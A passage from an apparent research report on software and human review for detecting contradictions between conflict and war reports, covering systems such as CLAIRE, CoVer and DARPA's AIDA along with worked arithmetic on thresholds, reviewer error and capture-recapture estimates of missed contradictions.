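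Another way to use the three answers is to compare one claim with a list of documents. *ConflictScore* (2026) counts a claim as disputed if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The claim that 30 people died in Talmira would count as disputed, because the foreign news site supports it and the human rights group contradicts it. Copied stories do no harm at this stage, because ten copies raise the same flag as one. Part of the test material is much less like war reporting and covers questions on which people hold different opinions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design.

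### Searching for evidence

A claim may also conflict with a document that nobody has grouped with it, so some systems search the whole archive. Semnani and colleagues compared three designs, all built on the same language models. The first retrieves 20 passages related to a claim, judges each one separately, and flags the claim if any passage refutes it. The second gives the model 20 passages together and asks for a score from 0 to 1.

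Judging several passages together can reveal a conflict that no two of them show. One Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second says the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of King Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century, not the 28th.

The third design, CLAIRE, is a language model agent that uses the results of each search to decide what to do next. It can take up to ten steps, with 15 passages per search. It can also request an explanation of an unfamiliar term or a note on how similarly named people, places or organisations differ. At the end, it gives a score from 0 to 1 and shows a person the evidence for that score.

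The task has a formal definition. Let *C* be a collection of documents and *f* an atomic fact taken from one of them. Then *f* is inconsistent if there is some set of documents *E* within *C* for which

NLI(*E*, *f*) = Refutes,

and it is consistent if no such set exists. Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first good piece of evidence, but this task cannot. Several Wikipedia passages might agree that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, while a table in another article has the title created 23 years earlier. A search that stopped after finding support would never reach the table.

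Under this definition, a flagged claim may still be true. The figures of 30 and 11 deaths in Talmira would both count as inconsistent, because each contradicts the other. No one can fully prove that a claim is consistent, because the search may have missed a passage that conflicts with it. The annotators read an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent.

### How well CLAIRE works

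Semnani and colleagues tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a browser extension that ran CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. The order was random. With CLAIRE, the editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour, and seven of the eight felt more confident in their work. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny and the researchers had picked articles they knew to contain several inconsistencies. On an ordinary article, the editors would have spent more time dismissing false flags, and one of them was already annoyed by how often the tool was wrong.

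A second test measured how common contradictions are in Wikipedia. CLAIRE checked 700 random facts and flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, a precision of about 52%. At least 3.3% of the sampled facts therefore contradicted something else in Wikipedia, with a margin of error of 1.7 points either way. The true share could be higher, because CLAIRE missed an unknown number of contradictions. History articles did worst of any category, most often because of conflicting numbers.

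For a fuller comparison, the researchers used a dataset they call WikiCollide, made up of the 955 facts that had passed the annotators' check. About 35% of these facts are inconsistent, roughly ten times the share in the random sample, so scores on the dataset do not predict precision in everyday use. The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would produce 50% and perfect ranking 100%. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a fact.

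| System (GPT-4o, test set) | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| Passages judged together | 69.0% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Passages judged one by one | 67.0% | 70.2% | 72.2% |

CLAIRE was the best of the three at ranking inconsistent facts above consistent ones, but it would still get the order wrong for a quarter of such pairs. Its lead over the simpler designs was small and it had the lowest F1 score, so the more elaborate search seems to have helped less than one might expect. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. A program that labelled every fact in the test set consistent would have been 59% accurate.

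All three systems often confused people or things that share a name. In one of the dataset's examples, the claim is that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859, and a search finds his father, a gunsmith of the same name born in 1805. Casualty lists pose the same problem, because relatives often die together and may share a name. The systems also flagged rounded figures, facts from different periods, opposing beliefs, differences between plans and actions, and differences between scholars' interpretations. An editor complained that CLAIRE flagged a whole list of buildings because it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

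Translation also caused false flags, as when an album had both a Japanese title and an English one. CLAIRE's prompt may be part of the cause. It includes a worked example in which two sources translate a Korean song's title as "Song is Universal" and "Universal Song", with a recommended inconsistency score of about 0.8, but the error analysis treats such variants as harmless. A monitoring team that reads reports in several languages would need to change that example before using the prompt. It would also have to test the system again, because Semnani and colleagues worked only in English and left contradictions between languages for future work.

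These results come from tests on an encyclopedia, using models that are now old. The main tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, was about as accurate but nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1. With such a model, moving the threshold would change very little, so a team would lose its main way of balancing false alarms against missed contradictions.

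### Results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 looked beyond flagging, at whether software can point to the sentences that conflict and whether it can decide which side is right. Both still relied mainly on GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, studied contradictions within single documents. They used 449 documents that each contained one inconsistent sentence and 442 that contained none. The documents averaged about 37 sentences. They argue that correctly reporting an inconsistency is of little use to a reader who cannot find it, so they scored the sentences that the model returned as evidence. If a document has two inconsistent sentences and the software returns four sentences, only one of which is right, the software has an evidence precision of 25%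 and an evidence recall of 50%. It gets no credit on a stricter measure that requires it to find every inconsistent sentence.

One method is to ask the model for inconsistent sentences, delete those from the document, and repeat until it finds no more. A final step removes weak sentences from the collected set. This method gave the best evidence overall on both test datasets, one of which was built for the study so that each document had two inconsistent sentences. On the simpler task of detecting whether a document contained any contradiction, no method was clearly better than the others.

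A conflict monitor could not rely on the final step to withdraw a false alarm, because that step has to keep at least one sentence. A reviewer would then receive a wrong flag with a quotation attached, which might make it more convincing. The evidence scores do not measure this problem, because Tan and colleagues calculated them only for documents that really were inconsistent.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, went further and used software to settle conflicts. They drew on Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections and context to posts, and collected 33,686 posts on which contributors disagreed about whether the post was misleading. They labelled 27,445 posts "refuted" and 6,241 "supported" based on users' ratings of the notes, so the labels reflect those users' judgement, which may be wrong.

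The CoVer system classifies each piece of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim. It also scores each piece on directness, how well details such as names and dates match, the reliability of the source, and how much information it contains. It averages the four scores for each piece, adds up the averages on each side, and chooses the side with the larger total. If that side supports the claim, a further check can still reject it.

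CoVer was right on 86.0% of the posts, but a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right on 81.5%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refuted and supported posts, is a fairer measure, and CoVer scored only 64.5%. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that it recognised about 99% of the refuted posts but only about 30% of the supported ones. Four of the five earlier methods in the main comparison had better balanced accuracy, and the best reached 76.1%. CoVer's lead in plain accuracy over its two closest competitors was not statistically significant.

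The design explains much of this. The system counts both ties and insufficient evidence as "refuted", and applies the extra check only to positive answers. That may be sensible for rumours on social media. In a war, where the accused party disputes many true reports of attacks, it would lead the system to reject true reports. Adding up scores also gives repeated claims more weight. If the two versions of the clinic story each scored 0.5 and the human rights group's report scored 0.9, the clinic story would outscore the report by 1.0 to 0.9, even though one version was copied from the other.

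### Graphs that keep rival accounts

Software can keep each conflicting account instead of choosing one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) to do this. DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives* explains that analysts often study text, images and video separately, and each analysis ends with one interpretation. They may drop an alternative because little evidence supports it, even if nothing contradicts it. When they combine their results, they see a consensus that does not exist. AIDA was meant to produce several explicit interpretations, attach a measure of confidence to each, and let the user change them or add new ones.

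The systems stored information as a knowledge graph, with points for people, places and events and lines for the connections between them. An attack might have one line to the attacker and another to the target. After flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine in 2014, different sources blamed Russian-linked forces, the Ukrainian military, terrorists or mechanical failure. A graph can hold all these explanations. A hypothesis is one consistent account taken from the graph, so it cannot include both Russian-linked forces and the Ukrainian military as the party that brought down the aircraft.

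*Query-Focused Scenario Construction* (2019) shows why whole accounts can be more useful than pairs of sentences. It illustrates this by sorting statements about MH17 into rival stories. One story is that there was a bomb on board, and it includes a supposed recording in which a Ukrainian pilot suggests an explosion inside the aircraft. The other is the Dutch-led investigation's finding that a Buk missile, fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists, hit the plane. A sentence about trucking the missile launcher in from Russia and a sentence about what the pilot said conflict only when read as parts of these stories.

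NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022) describes how the US standards agency tested AIDA's systems in 2019, 2020 and 2022. One program extracted information from each document, a second merged the results into a single graph, and a third drew rival accounts from it. The first round covered relations between Russia and Ukraine. The third covered the COVID-19 pandemic, and its output had changed to "claim frames", which record what somebody claimed, who claimed it and through which medium. These fields would suit a war monitor because they keep each claim, such as one made by a ministry, attributed to its source.

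*AIDA Scenario 1 Evaluation Topic Source Data, Annotation, Assessment* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2025) describes the 10,522 web pages used in the first round, which cover suspicious deaths in Ukraine, the deaths in Odessa on 2 May 2014, and the fighting around Sloviansk and Kramatorsk that year. Annotators labelled 386 of the pages in detail, marking claims that the source negated or hedged. According to *A Study in Contradiction* (Tracey, Bies and colleagues, 2022), the corpus covers English, Russian and Ukrainian, which makes it closer than Wikipedia to what a monitor reads each day.

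In a pilot test, annotators also marked whether each event supported or contradicted a given hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the Berkut riot police had fired on protesters at the Maidan in Kyiv. An event in which Berkut attacked an unnamed victim counted as partial support, while one in which protesters attacked other protesters counted as a contradiction. The contradiction label is too strict for a conflict monitor, because both attacks could have happened.

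The University of Texas team's 2019 results show that the technology was then far from practical use. *The UTexas system for TAC 2019 SM-KBP Task 3* (Cheng, Tomkovich and colleagues, 2019) describes the last of the three programs, which the team ran on three graphs made by other teams' software and one made by human annotators. The table gives the share of connections in the program's accounts that were correct, and the share of connections in experts' expected accounts that the program found.

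| Source of the graph | Connections correct | Expected connections found |
|---|---|---|
| Software, first graph | 25% | 0% |
| Software, second graph | 31% | 0.3% |
| Software, third graph | 37% | 0.3% |
| Human annotators | 80% | 1.0% |

Most of the wrong connections evidently came from the earlier steps, since accuracy more than doubled when the program used a graph built by people. Even with that graph, the program still left out 99% of what the experts expected. Cheng and colleagues had no training examples from the conflict itself, so they made artificial ones by merging the graphs of three unrelated documents, mostly Wikipedia articles about other wars. The merged graphs were much sparser than most of the real ones, and the program learned to build accounts that included very little. The experts also wrote the expected accounts from their own knowledge of the events, so some of the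 missing details may not have been in the graph.

These are one team's scores from the first of three rounds, and language models have since become far better at extraction. *GAIA Generating Alternatives for Interpretation and Analysis* (Freedman, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a later report from another AIDA team, says that the team gave the US Air Force Research Laboratory a complete system for detecting claims. *GraphAide* (2024) combined AIDA's source documents with a language model and a knowledge graph, but its developers assessed the answers only by reading and comparing them, so there is no error rate to compare with those from 2019.

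An earlier system, described in *Using soft-hard fusion for misinformation detection and pattern of life analysis* (Levchuk and Shabarekh, 2017), turned reports into a knowledge graph, looked for conflicts in it, and calculated a reliability score for each document and a credibility score for each source. It learned the scores from a small amount of labelled material and a larger amount of unlabelled material, and the scores had to be consistent with one another. Levchuk and Shabarekh tested the system on a dataset built from online investigations into the downing of MH17. This is real conflict reporting, but it covers a single event that investigators around the world examined for years. Most strikes leave far less evidence, and a source that is reliable about one strike may be wrong about the next.

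### Tests on war reporting

None of these studies measured how many contradictions between war reports a current language model finds, or how many it flags by mistake. AIDA's 2019 scores and the MH17 test come from older technology. CLAIRE, CoVer and the work by Tan and colleagues give more recent error rates, but for other kinds of text.

The study by Mohanty and colleagues is the closest in subject to this report. They collected 246,229 articles on the war in Ukraine, published between February 2022 and August 2024 by eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, China, the United States and Britain. They then examined 810 articles about four events: the Bucha massacre, the attack on the Mariupol hospital, the crisis at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and the Kursk offensive. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, labelled the claims, people checked the labels, and software grouped claims with similar meanings.

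Ukrainian and Western outlets tended to support one another's claims, and Russian outlets were consistent among themselves. Most contradictions were between the two camps. The outlets disagreed by attributing the same event to somebody else, emphasising other parts of it or leaving things out, and they rarely rebutted each other directly. Software that looks for denials or for two different answers to one question would therefore miss much of the disagreement.

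Mohanty and colleagues did not calculate precision or recall, and their examples show how hard that would be. In one pair, the Russian agency TASS reports that Russian forces repelled attacks and hit enemy positions near the border and in Ukraine's Sumy region. The *Kyiv Independent* reports that Russian forces attacked six border areas and settlements in Sumy on 7 June, causing at least 54 explosions. Mohanty and colleagues present these as contradictory claims about the same events. But the TASS sentence has no date, and Russian forces could have hit military positions and settlements on the same day. The reports give very different impressions of the fighting, but software using a strict definition of contradiction should not flag them.

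Translation adds another uncertainty. A quarter of the articles were in Russian or Chinese, and the researchers translated them by machine before the analysis. They chose the translation model after two native Chinese speakers rated the output of three models on ten articles from one Chinese news agency. They used the same model for Russian. A mistranslated verb or casualty figure could make two accurate reports appear to contradict each other, or hide a real contradiction.

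Muki and Owolabi's material could support a more direct test. Besides adding loaded phrases to descriptions of real events, they reversed some of the facts, so that an armed group in Cameroon that "shot and killed" a motorcyclist instead "shot and did not kill" him. In other versions they added "According to state media", which changes the source of the claim but not what happened. A good detector should flag the reversed facts and ignore the added attribution. But Muki and Owolabi tested only how models classified the events, so their results do not show whether the models would detect the contradiction.

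## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

The flagging threshold and the reviewer's mistakes together determine how many real contradictions a monitoring team finds and how many false ones it records.

### How the errors combine

In an invented example, a monitor holds reports on 10,000 events, and the reports on 400 of them contain a real contradiction, a base rate of 4%. The software flags 85% of the events with a contradiction (its recall) and 10% of those without one (its false-positive rate). A reviewer examines every flag and confirms 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, 5% of the false ones.

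| Stage | Real contradictions | False ones | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises 1,300 flags | 340 | 960 | 26% | 85% |
| Reviewer confirms 354 of them | 306 | 48 | 86% | 76.5% |

Only about a quarter of the flags are right, even though the software wrongly flags just one consistent event in ten. Consistent events outnumber contradictory ones by 24 to 1, so a tenth of them is still more than twice the number of contradictory events.

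The same calculation works for any team that can estimate five quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the software's recall, *f* its false-positive rate, *c* the share of real flags that the reviewer confirms, and *w* the share of false flags that the reviewer wrongly confirms. Then

final recall = *r* × *c*

and

correct confirmations ÷ wrong confirmations = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f* × *c*/*w*.

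In the example, the second line is 1/24 × 8.5 × 18, or about 6.4 correct confirmations for each wrong one. Because the two ratios multiply, the reviewer's ability to tell real flags from false ones matters as much as the software's. If the reviewer trusted the software too much and confirmed 18% of the false flags, *c*/*w* would drop from 18 to 5. Wrong confirmations would rise from 48 to 173, and precision would fall to about 64%. Recall would stay at 76.5%, so a team that counted only the real contradictions it found would not notice the extra errors.

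Medical researchers have seen the base-rate effect in practice. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of studies of a psychological treatment, online volunteers screened 10,198 records and marked 695 as possibly relevant. They caught 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%), but only 16% of the records they marked were eligible. Semnani and colleagues report a higher share for CLAIRE on random Wikipedia facts, where people confirmed 23 of its 44 flags (52%).

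Tests on balanced samples hide the effect of a low base rate on precision. In *Coding with the machines*, Overos, Hlatky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick out news articles about protests from a sample in which half the articles described one. A short prompt gave a precision of 78% and a recall of 91%. A longer prompt that listed the signs of a protest raised recall to 94% and lowered precision to 74%, much as a lower threshold would. The figures for the longer prompt imply that the model wrongly accepted about a third of the articles that did not describe a protest. At the same error rates, its precision would have been about 50% in the full collection, where 26% of the articles described a protest, and about 11% at a base rate of 4%.

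### Moving the threshold

Suppose the team in the invented example can choose between three thresholds, and the reviewer is equally accurate at each. The review times are based on four minutes per flag.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's recall | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| Flags | 2,780 | 1,300 | 568 |
| Review time | 185 hours | 87 hours | 38 hours |
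| Correct confirmations | 342 | 306 | 252 |
| Wrong confirmations | 120 | 48 | 14 |
| Final recall | 85.5% | 76.5% | 63% |
| Final precision | 74% | 86% | 95% |

Going from the middle threshold to the high one saves 49 hours and avoids 34 wrong confirmations, but it loses 54 real contradictions. Most teams would probably consider 54 minutes of work reasonable for each contradiction found. Going from the middle threshold to the low one takes another 99 hours and finds only 36 more real contradictions, at nearly three hours each. It also adds 72 wrong confirmations, so two-thirds of the additional entries are false. The overall precision of 74% doesn't show this, so a team should look at what each change adds as well as at the totals.

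Four minutes is a realistic time for a first decision. Colon, Evans and Hayden (2024), in *The Global Terrorism Database*, timed researchers as they recorded nine details of an attack from articles already grouped for them. This took an average of 217 seconds per attack, with a standard deviation of 170 seconds, so some attacks took far longer. Finding out who bombed the bakery in Talmira could take days. In four minutes, a reviewer can decide only whether two reports really disagree and whether the disagreement deserves more work.

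Suggested answers from a language model reduced the average time from 236 seconds to 197, or about 16%. The later paper by Gu and colleagues on the same experiment reports a 25% reduction, but that figure matches only the groups of articles that software had put together, many of which were invalid. For groups that only the experts had put together, the reduction was 4%.

A higher threshold also filters out few of the errors made in earlier steps. Gu and colleagues found that when an article didn't contain a detail such as the number of deaths, most models identified it as missing only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made up an answer. An invented toll of 40 contradicts a real toll of 11 as clearly as a genuine conflicting report would, so the detector may give the contradiction a very high score.

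### Weighing unequal costs

A missed contradiction leaves a disputed figure in the database as though it were settled. A contradiction flagged in error marks a sound report as disputed, and a government that wants to discredit the report can then cite the monitor's own entry. The size of these harms varies by case, so no single threshold suits every claim.

A team can make the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is real, *M* the cost of missing a real contradiction, *W* the cost of confirming a false one, and *t* the cost of the review itself. Reviewing the flag is worthwhile if

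*p* × *c* × *M* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *W*.

The team could measure the seriousness of each error by the hours of work it would give up to avoid it. For a routine dispute, *M* and *W* might both be ten hours. With the example's error rates and a four-minute review, any flag with more than a 6% chance of being real would be worth reviewing. If the team would give up 100 hours to avoid missing a contradiction about a bombed hospital, the cutoff falls to 0.6%.

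But wrongly recording a dispute about the hospital might also waste 100 hours, which would raise the cutoff back to about 5%. Better reviewing would help more than a lower threshold. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 1% of false flags instead of 5%, the cutoff would fall to about 1%, and the team could safely pursue much weaker leads.

The rule needs actual probabilities, and a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the flagged contradiction is real. The team can check this by grouping old flags by score and counting how many in each group turned out to be real.

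### More flags than hours

If nobody has time to read a flag, any real contradiction it marks is still missed. If the invented team has only 60 hours for its 1,300 flags, it can read 900. Reading them in order of arrival, it would confirm about 212 real contradictions, for a final recall of 53%. With the high threshold, it would confirm 252 in 38 hours. If it kept the middle threshold but read the highest-scoring flags first, it would confirm about 276 in the 60 hours.

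Ranking flags by score alone still puts trivial disputes ahead of grave ones. Reviewers should check a flag with a 30% chance of being real before one with a 90% chance if the first concerns who bombed a clinic and the second concerns whether a patrol clashed before or after midnight. Multiplying each flag's chance of being real by the harm that missing it would cause gives a sensible order.

The number of deaths is an obvious measure of consequence, but a team that ranked its flags this way would neglect small incidents. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimate that the main database of migrant deaths contains only 53% to 72% of the deadly incidents on that route between 2014 and 2025, and that small incidents are already the most likely to be missing. The team could set aside a few hours a week to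 review flags drawn at random from the bottom of the list, which would also let it estimate how many real contradictions the ranking leaves unread.

*Global Terrorism Database* (Miller and Wingenroth, 2023) describes a pilot project at the database in which eight researchers tried to keep up with the news in real time in April 2021. They read 13,747 articles that month, which took nearly all their working hours, and Miller and Wingenroth concluded that a team of eight could not keep this up. According to Colon and colleagues, only 16% of the articles contributed to a record, but this figure understates how many were relevant because many of the rest were redundant.

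Hiring more people might not have solved the problem, because researchers working on the same few days of news kept encountering the same attacks. They had to consult each other so often that a quarter of all messages sent in their coordination channel since 2016 came from that one month. Miller and Wingenroth suggest collecting data a few months after the attacks, when most of the reporting is complete and a researcher can read it all at once. A monitor that issues warnings can't wait that long for the most serious cases, but it could hold back minor flags until later reports arrive.

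Long queues may also make reviewers less accurate. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), a language model disagreed with human coders slightly more often over the last fifth of a set of Reddit documents. The study suggests that the coders were getting tired, but it assumes they worked through the documents in date order, and the later ones may have been harder.

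### Adding a second reviewer

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the team combines the two decisions. The table continues the invented example with the middle threshold, on the assumption that both reviewers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Real contradictions confirmed | False ones confirmed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 306 | 48 | 87 hours |
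| Both must confirm | 275 | 2 | 110 hours |
| Either may confirm | 337 | 94 | 150 hours |

If both reviewers must confirm a flag, the second needs to read only the 354 that the first confirmed. This takes little time and removes nearly all the false entries, but it loses another 31 real ones. If one confirmation is enough, the second reviewer reads the 946 flags that the first rejected, which takes much longer. A team might require two confirmations before publishing that a government lied about a strike, but accept one before marking a death toll as uncertain.

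Medical reviewers have measured how much a second screener helps. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and two people missed 3%. Working alone took about 60% less time. The gain from a second screener may vary widely, since single screeners in another review cited in the paper missed between none and 58% of the relevant studies.

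Two reviewers who lack the same knowledge may make the same mistakes. Overos and colleagues trained students to code articles about ethnic groups and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The students scored at least 0.93 on articles about African Americans, but only 0.48 when deciding whether an article was about Dalits in India. Further training did not fix this. For a dispute over Talmira, a second reviewer who knows the region would probably help more than another generalist.

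The second reviewer should also decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision. In the Global Terrorism Database's pilot, the teams that recoded the attacks could not see the preliminary answers. ACLED's later reviewers instead check existing entries, which can influence their judgement.

### Contradictions that nobody flagged

Reviewers never see the 60 contradictions that the software missed in the example, so someone who judged every flag perfectly would still find only 340 of the 400. The review would not reveal that any were missing, because reviewers could confirm the same 340 flags whether the true total was 350 or 3,000. HRDAG's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, by statisticians who study human rights violations, describes the same problem with victims of violence, where the documented cases alone cannot show how many others there were.

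A team may know that its reviewers confirm 90% of real flags without knowing its recall. Recall depends on the entire collection, as *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) stresses for searches of legal documents, so somebody has to examine material that the software did not flag.

The simplest method is to check a random sample of unflagged events. If a team checks 500 and finds no contradictions, it can be fairly confident that contradictions make up less than about 0.6% of unflagged events. If the true share were *p*, the chance of finding none in 500 events would be (1 − *p*)^500, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.6% and smaller when *p* is larger. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this 95% upper bound. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

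Even a tiny share of unflagged events can amount to many missed contradictions. The invented monitor has 8,700 unflagged events, and 0.6% of those is 52. The true number of missed contradictions is 60, so a sample of 500 unflagged events would contain three or four on average, and would contain none only about 3% of the time. If the team found three, its best estimate of the total missed would again be 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 152. That interval corresponds to a recall between 69% and 97% for the software.

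Larger samples narrow the range but take longer to check. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how legal reviewers came to fixate on samples of 2,399 documents, because that number gives a margin of error of two percentage points. The margin is much smaller for rare items, about a third of a point. This matters here because two points would be 174 of the 8,700 events, too wide a margin to be useful. But checking 2,399 events at four minutes each would take 160 hours, nearly twice the time needed to review every flag. Reviewers could save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed contradictions are more likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards.

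All these figures also depend on the assumption that the people checking the sample notice every contradiction in it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers that finding no harmful effects proves little unless they looked thoroughly. When an event is unflagged, the reviewer isn't given conflicting passages to compare, so a four-minute check could easily miss a contradiction.

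### Comparing two searches

A team can also estimate the total from the overlap between two searches, a method known as capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. Suppose that analysts search the reports without seeing the software's flags and find 120 real contradictions. The software has found 340, and 102 are on both lists. The software therefore found 102 of the analysts' 120, or 85%. If it found the same share of all contradictions, the total is 340 ÷ 0.85, or 400. In general,

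estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

The two searches together found 358 different contradictions, so an estimated 42 remain.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the conditions for this formula. The sources must be independent, items on the two lists must be matched correctly, every item must be equally easy to find, and the population must not change. A monitor can meet the last condition by running both searches on the same frozen set of reports.

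Matching errors can distort the estimate considerably. If the team failed to recognise 12 of the 102 shared contradictions, perhaps because the analysts had described them differently, the estimate would rise from 400 to 453. Treating separate contradictions as the same one would lower it. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic* explains this effect for lists of deaths in Yemen. The lists must also contain only real contradictions. If the team used the reviewer's 354 confirmations instead of the 340 real flags, the estimate would be about 460, because the confirmations include 48 mistakes and leave out 34 real contradictions that the reviewer wrongly rejected.

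Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If a contradiction on one list is more likely than average to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. This can happen even when neither search influences the other. Suppose 200 contradictions concern death tolls and another 200 concern who was responsible. The software finds 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the analysts find 50% and 10%. Their lists contain 240 and 120 contradictions, with 96 in common, which gives an estimate of 300 instead of 400. Estimating the groups separately gives the correct total of 200 for each. Searches by two language models trained on much the same text would probably have this problem, since the models would tend to miss the same subtle contradictions.

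A third search lets the team test whether the software's and the analysts' searches are independent. The team divides the contradictions that the third search found into those the analysts also caught and those they missed, then compares the share of each group that the software caught. If it caught 97% of the first group and 80% of the second, the two searches are probably not independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason.

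*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* compared three sources of breast cancer cases two at a time and estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766. A test of this kind showed that cases in one source of the first pair were less likely than other cases to appear in the pair's other source, which had inflated the estimate of 958. The researchers merged those two sources, compared the combined list with the third, and got 803.

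Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many violent events go unrecorded. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, compared Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of conflict in Africa and estimated that the two agencies together captured about 76% of events. The agencies missed far fewer of the more significant events. Zens and Sigman, studying the Mediterranean, sorted the sources behind each recorded incident into four groups: international organisations, governments, NGOs and the media. They used a model that allows the groups to depend on one another, because journalists often rely on official statements. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* had a similar difficulty because two of its lists of deaths drew on social media.

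Zens and Sigman also point out that the database's staff may not record every source that reported an incident, so a missing source label doesn't prove that the source didn't report it. A monitoring team could create the same problem, so each search needs its own complete log. If an analyst finds a contradiction but doesn't write it down because the software has already flagged it, the overlap will look smaller than it was and the estimate will be too high.

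The method can also help a team decide when to stop looking. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related estimator during document review, so that reviewers can stop once they have probably found their target share of the relevant documents. In the study's simulations, a cautious version based on the 95% confidence interval took less work than earlier methods to reach similar recall.

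### Error rates measured in practice

No conflict monitor appears to have published the error rates of its contradiction flags before and after human review. One obstacle is the lack of a reliable record to check the flags against. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg, 2025) criticised a comparison of four conflict datasets for using one of them, ACLED, as the standard for judging the others. Öberg directs UCDP, a competitor of ACLED, but his objection applies to any dataset, including his own.

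Without review, error rates can be very high. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) found that only 21% of the working links in GDELT's fully automated protest records led to a distinct, real protest. The study is a decade old and tested whether events had happened, not whether reports contradicted each other.

The Global Terrorism Database's pilot comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. Researchers first recorded attacks from early reports. Specialist teams later recoded the same attacks using more articles and further rounds of review. For the 794 attacks that remained in the final data, the table shows how often the early record agreed with the final one.

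| Detail | Early record agreed with final record |
|---|---|
| Province or state | 97% |
| Perpetrator group | 95% |
| Number killed | 89% |
| Number injured | 89% |
| Type of weapon | 84% |
| Type of target | 76% |

The final record may be wrong, so these figures measure how much the later work changed the early record, not how close that work came to the truth. New reports rarely led to changes in the recorded weapons and targets, so most of those changes seem to have come from more careful coding. In 65% of the disagreements over targets, the final record listed several kinds of target and the early one did not.

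Reviewers also deleted 57 of the 1,084 records originally created, only two of them because of new information. Most of the others were duplicates or attacks that did not meet the database's definition. The team caught 21 of the 57 during the first pass and the other 36 at later stages, which suggests a single round of review would have missed most of them.

During the first pass, the researchers marked 43 records as especially uncertain. The team later deleted 57 records, including 14 of those marked, so the mark predicted deletion with a precision of 33% and a recall of 25%. Software that flags contradictions could do much better or worse, since people made these marks and were judging whether an attack belonged in the database at all. But the team found the other three-quarters of the deleted records only because later reviewers also examined unmarked records.

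## Verifying a flagged contradiction

After confirming that two reports disagree, a reviewer has the slower task of finding out which one, if either, is right. This means tracing the published claims back to whoever saw, filmed or counted something. The order of the steps matters because measuring shadows in a video, for example, is wasted effort if the two reports describe different strikes.

### Working back to the first source

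The reviewer first writes out both claims in their original words, with the source and date of each. Suppose the software has flagged "30 dead" against "11 dead" in Talmira. The first claim comes from a foreign news site that reported "30 killed", and the second from a human rights group's list of 11 names. "30 killed" is a mistranslation of a rebel channel's "30 casualties", so the dispute over the death toll mostly disappears before the reviewer examines any evidence from the scene.

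Next, the reviewer checks whether the claims concern the same event, using details that neither side has much reason to falsify, such as the exact time of the explosion or the hospital that took in the wounded. For the ministry's statement, the reviewer looks for signs of an attack in Veshti. A burned-out depot there would suggest that the claims describe different events and the flag was false. If satellite images from the following days show every depot in Veshti intact, the ministry is probably describing the same event.

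To trace a claim, a reviewer follows each "according to" back to somebody with direct knowledge and searches for the earliest copy of each picture or phrase. Even a reprint that looks faithful may differ from the original. The *Las Vegas Review-Journal* republished the Associated Press article *AP releases new analysis of video*, about an explosion at a Gaza hospital, with "militant" changed to "terrorist". Anyone quoting that copy would attribute to AP a judgement it didn't make.

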